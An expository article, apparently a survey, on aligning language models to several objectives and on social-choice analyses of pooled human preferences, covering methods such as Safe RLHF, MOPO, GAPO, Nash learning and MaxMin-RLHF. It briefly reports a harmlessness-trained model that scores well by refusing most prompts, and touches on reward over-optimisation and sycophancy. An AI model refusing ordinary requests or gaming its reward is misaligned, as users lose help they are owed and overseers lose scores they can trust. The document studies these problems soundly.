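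Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model to find new prompts that made it misbehave. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful than the original, and the method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a related safety dataset, also reports that Alpaca-7B's cost scores fell after this kind of training.

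A limit on an average, like an average reward, does not distinguish balanced answers from a mixture of extremes. In the earlier example, suppose the limit is an average safety of at least 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives A four times in seven and C three times in seven, for an average helpfulness of 0.6. If every answer had to reach a safety of 0.5, A would be ruled out and the best choice would be B, the balanced answer.

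*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a later test of Safe RLHF on a different model, Mistral-7B. Before training, the model's average cost was −1.78, well within the safe range below zero, even though 31% of its answers were harmful. Safe RLHF raised its helpfulness score from 2.3 to 5.0 and left the share of harmful answers at about 32%. Li and colleagues suspect that λ fell quickly because the model was already close to meeting the limit. The limit was either too loose or applied to the wrong quantity. Li and colleagues count the result against Safe RLHF, but a method that maximises helpfulness within a limit is not designed to go further once the limit is met.

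Training may also fail to meet the limit. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that methods with an adjustable multiplier often oscillate or satisfy their constraints only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of meeting the limit, and replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model frozen and sets the balance between reward and cost during generation.

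### Switching between rewards

Meta took a simpler route with Llama 2, an open model it released in 2023. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety and used only one of them for each answer:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } r_{\text{safety}} < 0.15,\\ r_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because the switch applies to each answer separately, it can favour balanced ones. With a threshold of 0.3 in the example above, A would get its safety score of 0.2, while B and C would get their helpfulness scores of 0.5 and 0.2, so B would score highest. The conditioned length reward in the GDPO experiments works similarly.

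Switching between two scores requires them to be comparable, because an answer just above the threshold is scored on a different scale from one just below it. The safety model also has to be right about individual answers. On Meta's own test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. The tags on risky prompts compensate for some of the unsafe answers that the threshold misses.

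### Limits against over-optimisation

A limit can also cap a reward that developers want to increase only up to a point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 for dialogue on a combination of reward models. For each component, they looked for the level beyond which higher scores coincided with lower quality on a separate evaluation measure. These levels depended on how the components were correlated, so developers cannot find them by tuning each reward alone. The researchers then trained with a multiplier on each component that removes the policy's incentive to push the score beyond that level. A fixed weight would leave that incentive in place. However, finding the levels requires some access to the true measure, which RLHF usually lacks.

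### Floors stated as win rates

A limit on a learned score is hard to interpret if the score's units have no clear meaning. Agnihotri and colleagues avoid this problem with multi-objective preference optimisation (MOPO), which uses preference probabilities instead. For one primary objective, MOPO maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answers to those in the data, while setting a minimum for the corresponding probability on every other objective. For example, a developer can require that people judge the model's letters more courteous than the existing ones at least 60% of the time.

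MOPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and needs no reward models. Because the dataset is finite, a policy can appear to meet a floor that it would miss in use. To guard against this, MOPO reweights the data, within a set KL distance, to make the policy look worse, and requires this pessimistic estimate to meet the floor.

For a fixed set of multipliers, its solution is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\big[p(y) + \textstyle\sum_k \lambda_k q_k(y)\big]/\eta\Big),$$

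where p(y) is the probability that people prefer y on the primary objective and q_k(y) the probability on objective k. This is the optimal policy for a weighted sum with weights 1, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. A floor therefore gives access to no policy that some set of weights could not also produce. It saves the developer from having to search for those weights. If no policy can meet all the floors, the problem has no solution, and floors set too low have no effect.

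Agnihotri and colleagues report that MOPO came close to the true front in toy problems where they could compute it. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, it earned higher rewards than the methods they compared it with. The tests on human data included a dialogue task and a task of summarizing Reddit posts.

### Many trade-offs from little training

Whether a developer uses weights or limits, each new trade-off normally requires another training run. Several methods try to avoid that cost.

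*Rewarded soups*, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model per reward from the same starting point and then averages the models' parameters. With two models θ₁ and θ₂, the model for a weighting w is wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂, so two training runs give a continuous range of models. The averaged model often behaves like a compromise between the two when both have stayed close to their starting point, but this is not guaranteed.

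Averaging models loses some quality. Li and colleagues compared rewarded soups with separate training on each weighted sum, using Mistral-7B and four weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The separately trained models dominated the averaged ones. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more even results with equal weights. On LLaMA-7B, averaging scored 0.93 on helpfulness, against 0.76 for training on the weighted sum, but −0.11 on harmlessness, against 0.31.

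Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues, makes each run cheaper but does not reduce the number of runs. Suppose the target is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. DPO's identity expresses that total through the policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so subtracting w₂r₂ and dividing by w₁ leaves r₁. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons on the first objective gives the loss

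$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \eta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)} - w_2\big(r_2(y_c)-r_2(y_r)\big)\Big]\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with a margin. If people chose letter y_c for its firmness but it is less courteous than y_r, the last term, including its minus sign, is positive. Training then pushes the policy towards y_c less strongly. MODPO needs no reinforcement learning, but it needs a reward model for r₂ and a new training run for every weighting.

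In multi-objective control (MOC), He et al. instead train a single model that takes the trade-off as input. They put the encoded weights, such as 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness, in front of the prompt, and the model learns to answer accordingly. Training draws from eleven weightings between the two extremes. It maximises the weighted sum of the rewards, with a penalty when the vector of average rewards is too far from the vector of weights. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model this way on one workstation graphics card.

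They compared methods by *hypervolume*, the area of the reward plane that a method's models dominate, measured from a fixed point. Larger is better.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Separate runs on weighted sums | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.1 | 8.9 |

The comparison favours MOC somewhat, because the separate runs covered only five weightings and extra points can only add area. But rewarded soups used all eleven and also did worse. The claim that MOC follows the requested weights better than every alternative has less support. Its models' behaviour matched the order of the weights perfectly, but so did that of the separately trained models, and rewarded soups came close, with a rank correlation of 1.00 on one task and 0.96 on the other. MOC also handled weightings it had not seen in training, although these lay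 between weightings it had seen.

MOC's penalty oddly treats a weight of 0.7 as a target of 0.7 for the average reward, which makes sense only if the rewards are on the same scale as the weights. It also penalizes an average reward for exceeding its target. All the scores came from reward models, with no human evaluation.

### When objectives pull in opposite directions

All the weighted-sum methods can make one objective worse during training, even when the final model is fine. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change in the model's parameters improves it fastest. Suppose the model has only two parameters, the gradient for firmness is (4, 0), and the gradient for courtesy is (−1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5). A small step in that direction improves firmness but makes courtesy worse, because its dot product with the courtesy gradient is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.

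*Multiple-gradient descent* chooses the weights afresh at each step. It looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i = 1.$$

In the example, the solution puts a weight of 0.23 on firmness and gives the direction (0.15, 0.77), which improves both objectives equally fast. If the shortest vector is zero, no small step improves all objectives at once, and the policy is called *Pareto stationary*. Every policy on the front is Pareto stationary, but the reverse may not be true.

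Li and colleagues object that objectives should not progress equally when one is nearly optimised and another is far from it. The objective with the smallest gradient then largely determines the step. Their method, gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), divides each gradient by its length before solving the same problem, so that objectives with larger gradients improve faster. To save memory, they used only the gradients of the model's last layer. Their results for Mistral-7B on a helpfulness and harmlessness test set were as follows:

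| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

The model trained only on harmlessness achieved its score by refusing most prompts. The same two models supplied both the training rewards and the scores, so over-optimisation could inflate the scores. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF.

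A second version lets users set weights. It adds the unit-length gradients with those weights, so it no longer guarantees that every objective improves. For example, if two gradients point 120 degrees apart and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the step makes the second objective worse. This may be why the method beat ordinary weighted sums in most cases with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but did slightly worse with 0.2 and 0.8.

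*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids comparing gradients, which have billions of entries each. PAMA replaces the gradients with the advantages and sets negative advantages to zero. The solution to the shortest-vector problem is then the smallest of the separate advantages. An output that does better than expected on one objective therefore has a combined advantage of zero unless it also does better than expected on the others. PAMA thus favours answers that are good on every objective, much like the minimum that Williams tried.

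He and Maghsudi tested the method on GPT-2 (125 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion), and it achieved a higher overall reward on all three than a fixed weighted sum and an approximate form of multiple-gradient descent. The evidence is thin, though, because they report the results as training curves and one of the two rewards was always for longer text, paired with positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness. In the humour test, the model trained on the weighted sum learned to write at length and largely ignored humour, but this could be just because the rewards were on different scales. They also argue that methods that compare full gradients are infeasible for large language models, but others have since used one to train such models.

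*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that uses one DPO loss per objective and no reward models. Chen, Li and colleagues applied it to 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on eight data-centre graphics cards. RACO combines the gradients of the losses using the user's weights, then adds a correction of limited length towards the objective that would otherwise do worst. This correction can overshoot. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it tended to favour the objective the user cared about less. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it.

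One set of tests used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. The better summary was longer in 60% of pairs, so the objectives often conflicted. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, but only RACO also improved brevity. Across five weightings, RACO produced the best Pareto front on both models tested.

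The safety results were less uniform. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's answers with those of two other methods on four Qwen and Gemma models. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates of 53% to 77%. With equal weights it won five and narrowly lost three, and with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 some of its win rates fell to between 43% and 48%. Chen and colleagues had instructed the judge to put harmlessness first, while RACO at that weight tended to give up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

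RACO's convergence proof shows that any point its training converges to is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so the correction adds no new kind of trade-off. Its benefit must come from taking a better path during training, which can lead to a different stationary point or make more progress in a limited number of steps.

### Who picks the weights or limits

With all of these algorithms, someone still has to choose where on the front a model should be. The developer sets d and the 14 categories of harm in Safe RLHF, the floors in MOPO, and the weights in RACO. MOC lets the user choose, but the user may have little idea what to ask for. Agnihotri and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice.

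In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu and colleagues tried to infer the weights from data. They scored answers that people had preferred with several reward models and turned the scores into weights that sum to one, with higher scores getting larger weights. They then trained a small model to predict those weights from the prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B trained with weights chosen for each prompt had a 50.4% win rate against GPT-4o after correcting for length, compared with 44.8% when trained with equal weights. On Arena-Hard, a more difficult benchmark, the win rates against an earlier GPT-4 model were 63.5% with weights chosen for each prompt and 44.2% with equal weights.

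Weights that depend on the prompt therefore seem useful, but it is doubtful that they measure what people care about. A preferred answer may score highly for honesty because honesty was easy on that prompt, or because the honesty model gives everything a high score. The weights also reflect whatever swayed the people who chose the answers, such as the preference for sycophancy that Williams found. A developer can spot such an influence in a single set of fitted weights, but it is harder to notice when a model predicts new weights for every prompt. Such a model also learns from the choices of many people, who may have wanted different trade-offs.

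## What pooled comparisons from disagreeing people produce

A reward model trained on many people's choices has to give each answer a single score, even if those people want different things. Fitting the model therefore combines their preferences, much as a vote would.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed which voting rule this is. With unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century French proponent of the rule. The Borda count of an answer y is the probability that a random evaluator prefers it to a random rival:

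$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \text{ preferred to } y')\big],$$

where μ is the distribution from which developers draw answers for comparison.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts each score r(y) until no small change reduces the loss. At that point

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big],$$

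so the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals the actual one. The right-hand side rises with r(y), which means that a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score. The equation is much older than RLHF, as Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model scores red highest. Yet a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours, which makes blue the *Condorcet winner*.

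Red is arguably a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and mention the classic complaint that such answers tend to be bland.

The influence of green is harder to defend. Green is nobody's favourite, but how often it appears in the data can change whether red or blue wins. If green never appears, blue wins by three votes to two. If red and blue appear equally often, red wins only when green appears more than half as often as each of them. This matters for language models because they produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies can change which other answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

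The result also depends on how developers process the labels. Many projects collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the *Copeland rule*, ranking answers by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests and red wins one, so the same five people's labels now produce a reward model that favours blue.

### Hidden context

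Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity or the objective she was told to judge by. The Borda result therefore also applies when developers mix helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in one dataset without marking which is which.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot serves college applicants, most of them from high-income families. These applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little from this, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

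Evaluators may also have a reason to lie. In the colour example, suppose two of the three people who like blue best claim to prefer green to red. Red then drops to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each answer. An answer that does about equally well against strong and weak alternatives probably gets high scores from some evaluators and low scores from others, so the model gives it a wide distribution. The method can also estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context.

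They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons favoured helpful and honest answers and others favoured refusing harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without labels for the two kinds of comparison. This also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so an answer that complies is good by one standard and terrible by the other. Ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate of their score greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured these answers. The same pessimism would also count against harmless answers that people disagree about, so a developer still has to decide when disagreement should lower a score.

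### Strength of preference

The Borda count uses only how often answers win, and that can be a poor guide to how much people value them. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. If everyone chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with sharpness β, the share of comparisons that A wins is

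$$0.6\,\sigma(0.1\beta) + 0.4\,\sigma(-\beta).$$

At β = 5, A wins 38% of comparisons, so the reward model correctly scores B higher. The majority prefer A so slightly that they often choose B, while the minority almost always choose B. When β exceeds about 16, A wins more than half of the comparisons, and its share approaches 60% as β grows. At high β, both groups almost always choose the option they prefer, so a slight preference for A counts as much as a strong preference for B.

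So more consistent evaluators can make the result worse. Random errors only slow down learning from a single person, but in a mixed population they also carry information, because people make more errors when they care less. When β is small, σ is nearly a straight line, so the pooled win rates depend almost entirely on average utilities. This no longer holds at larger β, because σ curves.

### How much average utility is lost

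*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by a training method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example, a policy that always gives answer A has a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9, when β is above 16. A method's overall distortion is its worst case over all possible populations, assuming utilities between 0 and 1 and unlimited comparisons.

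They found that some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to β/2 once β is larger than about 5.

To see why, take β = 5 and suppose that 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses the special answer, and the large group chooses against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so the pooled votes split almost evenly on every pair of answers. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the comparisons don't identify it.

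Collecting several comparisons from each user could in principle help, because a method could use patterns in each person's choices. But the bound still holds for any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer, as RLHF does without a KL limit.

In that case RLHF picks the Borda winner, and its worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β and always at most D(β)². The table compares this upper bound with the unavoidable loss.

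| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Ceiling for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL limit, the result can be far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers and β = 10. In it, 99.98% of users value Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while the other 0.02% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. On average, users value X 500 times as much as Y, and X wins 73% of their direct comparisons. Both almost always lose to Z, but Y beats Z in 0.0245% of comparisons and X in only 0.0223%, because of the few users who value Y highly.

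Now suppose the data contains Z more than 21,000 times as often as X or Y. Comparisons with Z then determine the scores, and Y scores higher than X. This would do no harm without a KL limit, because RLHF would train the policy to produce Z. But suppose the reference policy splits its answers between X and Y and almost never produces Z. Under a moderate KL limit, training can shift probability freely between X and Y but can barely raise the probability of Z. The trained policy therefore produces Y, which has about 1/500 of the average utility of X. In constructions like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. The distortion can be unbounded if developers also choose which answers to pair together.

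The same concern applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena ranks the language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, and it picks new and highly ranked ones for comparison more often. Gölz and colleagues' results imply that the top-ranked language model may be much less useful on average than another on the leaderboard.

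### Nash learning

One alternative is to skip the single score and train directly on pairwise preferences, which is most useful when the pooled preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank three letters A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each user is consistent. No set of scores can reproduce it, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show with the same win rates in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each two-thirds majority would require a score difference of log 2, so the three differences would sum to 3 log 2, but score differences around a cycle always sum to zero. If the pairs appear equally often, the reward model gives all three letters the same score, and RLHF leaves their relative probabilities the same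 as in the reference policy.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced for language models, instead looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a random user prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. The method seeks

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a game in which each player picks a policy and tries to produce the preferred answer. Since both players have the same options, neither can guarantee winning more than half the time, but there is always a policy that guarantees at least half. In the cycle, always answering A loses to always answering C, but choosing each letter a third of the time ties with every other policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, such as blue in the colour example, the policy that guarantees at least half always gives that answer. Voting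 theorists call this policy's distribution over answers a *maximal lottery*.

For a language model, nobody can list all the rival policies, so training approximates the solution by self-play, improving the policy against opponents taken from its own training history. A KL penalty applies to both players:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

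Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds D(β), so no method can have a better worst-case guarantee from one comparison per user. This holds with or without the KL limit and however developers choose the pairs.

The proof begins by letting the best possible policy within the KL limit play as the rival. Nash learning produces a policy that wins at least half of these comparisons on average. The next step is to bound the win rates by straight lines. Writing U for average utility, for any two answers

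$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(x) - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(y).$$

Averaging over the answers of both policies makes the left-hand side at least zero. So β/4 times the Nash policy's utility is at least (σ(β) − ½) times the best policy's utility, and the ratio of these two constants is D(β).

Nash learning does not recover strength of preference, though. With only two answers, it picks whichever wins more comparisons, just as RLHF does without a KL penalty. In the earlier example, it too switches from B to A above a β of about 16. Its guarantee covers average utility and does not extend to any particular group of users. Gölz and colleagues analysed one prompt at a time, with a policy that can take any form, so their results leave out the errors a real model makes when it generalises between prompts.

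### Where the exponential loss comes from

In the example with X, Y and Z, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues recognised that their construction relied on this mismatch, and left open what happens when developers draw the compared answers from the reference policy.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026) for a version of RLHF with *reward clipping*, which keeps scores within a fixed range. They measured the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, they found that the worst-case distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most a constant times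 β. Every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2, so RLHF is optimal up to a constant factor when there is no mismatch.

This makes the exponential result a much weaker argument against RLHF. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can keep the mismatch small by collecting comparisons of the reference policy's own answers, but it may be large if they reuse comparisons of other models' answers.

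Nash learning still has some advantage in the worst case because its guarantee does not depend on a match. Even with a perfect match, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound of about β for ordinary RLHF is twice the upper bound for Nash learning when β is large. But these bounds describe the worst case over all possible populations, so they do not show how much average utility either method loses with real users.

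### Unanimity and majority rule

Other researchers have examined whether reward models satisfy basic requirements for a voting rule, without assuming that utilities can be measured. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied two of these requirements in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model ranks the first higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the model produces it.

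The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. In the colour example, the majority ranking is blue, red, green, while the Borda count puts red first. But the Borda result assumes that each answer can have any score. In practice a reward model calculates its scores from features of the answers, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting them with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both requirements.

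A simplified version of their construction shows how a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose the model scores letters to a landlord on firmness and courtesy, in that order. The data contains two nearly identical letters at (2, 1), two at (1, 1) and two near (0, 0). When comparing letters from different groups, 60% of users always prefer the firmer letter and 40% always prefer the less firm one.

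Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) therefore changes users' preferences as much as moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1), so both steps must add the same amount to the score. The second step changes only firmness, so firmness also accounts for all of the first step, and courtesy gets a weight of about zero.

Suppose one of the two letters near (0, 0) is slightly less firm and somewhat more courteous than the other. Everyone values courtesy enough to prefer the more courteous letter. The reward model gives that letter the lower score because it rewards firmness and ignores courtesy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof relies on making the difference between the two unanimously ranked answers vanishingly small. Their comparison then hardly affects the fit.

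The violation in this construction does users almost no harm, because the two letters are nearly the same. Halpern and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the original paper, say that unanimity is worth studying even though perfect agreement is rare, because every standard voting rule satisfies unanimity. They also describe fixed features as a convenient special case, since developers often train the features together with the scores, but they cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer reward models.

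Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both requirements. It favours answers that win many majority contests, but only considers rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. They proved that any linear rule based on majority preferences alone must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real data, including data with missing comparisons and cycles. Extending the algorithm to non-linear reward models remains an open problem.

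Xiao and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for RLHF. As Dong and colleagues summarise it, RLHF satisfies majority consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This can be reconciled with the colour example if the condition means that each pair of answers gets only one label. Every win rate in the data is then 0 or 1, so with equal sampling the Borda count counts pairs won, as the Copeland rule does, and an answer that wins all its comparisons comes first.

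However, the "majority" on each pair is then just one person's choice. If a random member of the group of five compares red with blue, the label has a 40% chance of contradicting the group's majority. The reward model can fit the labels it received and still not match the population's preferences. This matters mainly where people are closely divided.

How often preferences form cycles is also disputed. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there must be a cycle if there is no Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other. A cycle can also exist when there is a winner, because the other answers can form one among themselves. With three answers and completely random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of annotators grows, but it approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues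 cite a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, which cannot be true for any fixed number of answers. Real preferences are not random, so cycles may be rarer than these results suggest.

Dong and colleagues add that the number of visible cycles depends on the reward model. A model that cannot distinguish two answers gives them the same score, so cycles that involve the difference between them do not appear. More detailed features let the model distinguish more answers, but also reveal more cycles that no score can fit. On three real datasets, covering jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone cannot explain the higher error with more features, because a model with more features can reproduce a simpler model's scores if the layer that calculates the scores is flexible enough.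 The extra error must come from limits on the data, the training or that layer.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

If everyone is indifferent between two answers, each wins half the comparisons. The same happens if half the users love the first answer and hate the second, and the other half feel the opposite. Halpern and colleagues point out that no method can distinguish these two populations using only one comparison per person, although a developer who wants to avoid answers that some users hate would treat them differently.

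Slightly richer data can help. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of user and how common each type is. Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also provide this information, and the time someone takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

Developers can also record what type of user made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information of this kind improves the trained policy, and that feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best policy. But no loss applied directly to the policy, as in DPO, can both guarantee that result and use the data efficiently.

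Comparisons can mislead even when they all come from one evaluator who makes no mistakes. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, compare a model's choice of strategy to an election in which the questions are the voters. In one version of their example, a model has three strategies and cannot tell in advance which suits a question. The utilities might be as follows.

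| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 3 |

The careful strategy is not the best on any question, so the direct one wins the Borda count even though it fails completely on the third. Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF has done less for reasoning than for following instructions. A model that checks its work and backtracks may look slightly worse on easy questions and do much better on hard ones, but each comparison counts the same.

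They prove that no training method can avoid this problem using comparisons alone, even if they are noiseless and unlimited. For any pretrained model with m strategies, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best possible model by a factor of at least order √m. This is again a worst-case bound, and it assumes the model faces far more kinds of question than it can distinguish.

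Zhao and colleagues conclude that such tasks need people to score answers on a meaningful scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical utilities by least squares recovers the average utility of each answer, even with hidden context. But collecting those numbers is also difficult. One evaluator's 7 out of 10 may express the same satisfaction as another's 9, and an evaluator who wants more influence can give only 1s and 10s.

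## Serving groups and individuals who disagree

If developers record who made each comparison, they do not have to pool everyone's preferences. They can train a model to improve its answers for whichever group it serves worst, give different groups different answers, or adapt the model to each user. They can also ask people to agree on written principles before training starts.

### Protecting the worst-off group

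A single reward serves minorities badly. Suppose 20% of users prefer the short version of a letter 90% of the time, while the other 80% prefer it 30% of the time. In the pooled data, the short version wins 42% of comparisons, which is 12 points from the majority's rate and 48 points from the minority's. In general, the pooled rate differs from a group's own rate by (1 − s) times the difference between that group's rate and everyone else's, where s is the group's share of the data.

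Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, carry this through to the trained policy. They measure how far the policy falls short of the best one for a given group, on that group's own penalised objective, and prove that the shortfall is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-s)}{\eta^2},$$

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. (Their outline of the proof squares the error in the reward, which would give ε²(1 − s)² instead, a weaker bound of the same kind.) They call this an impossibility result, but it applies more widely than to RLHF with one reward. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be the best for both, and their own method also trains a single policy.

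What they change is the goal, which becomes to maximise the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r_u(x,y)\,]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

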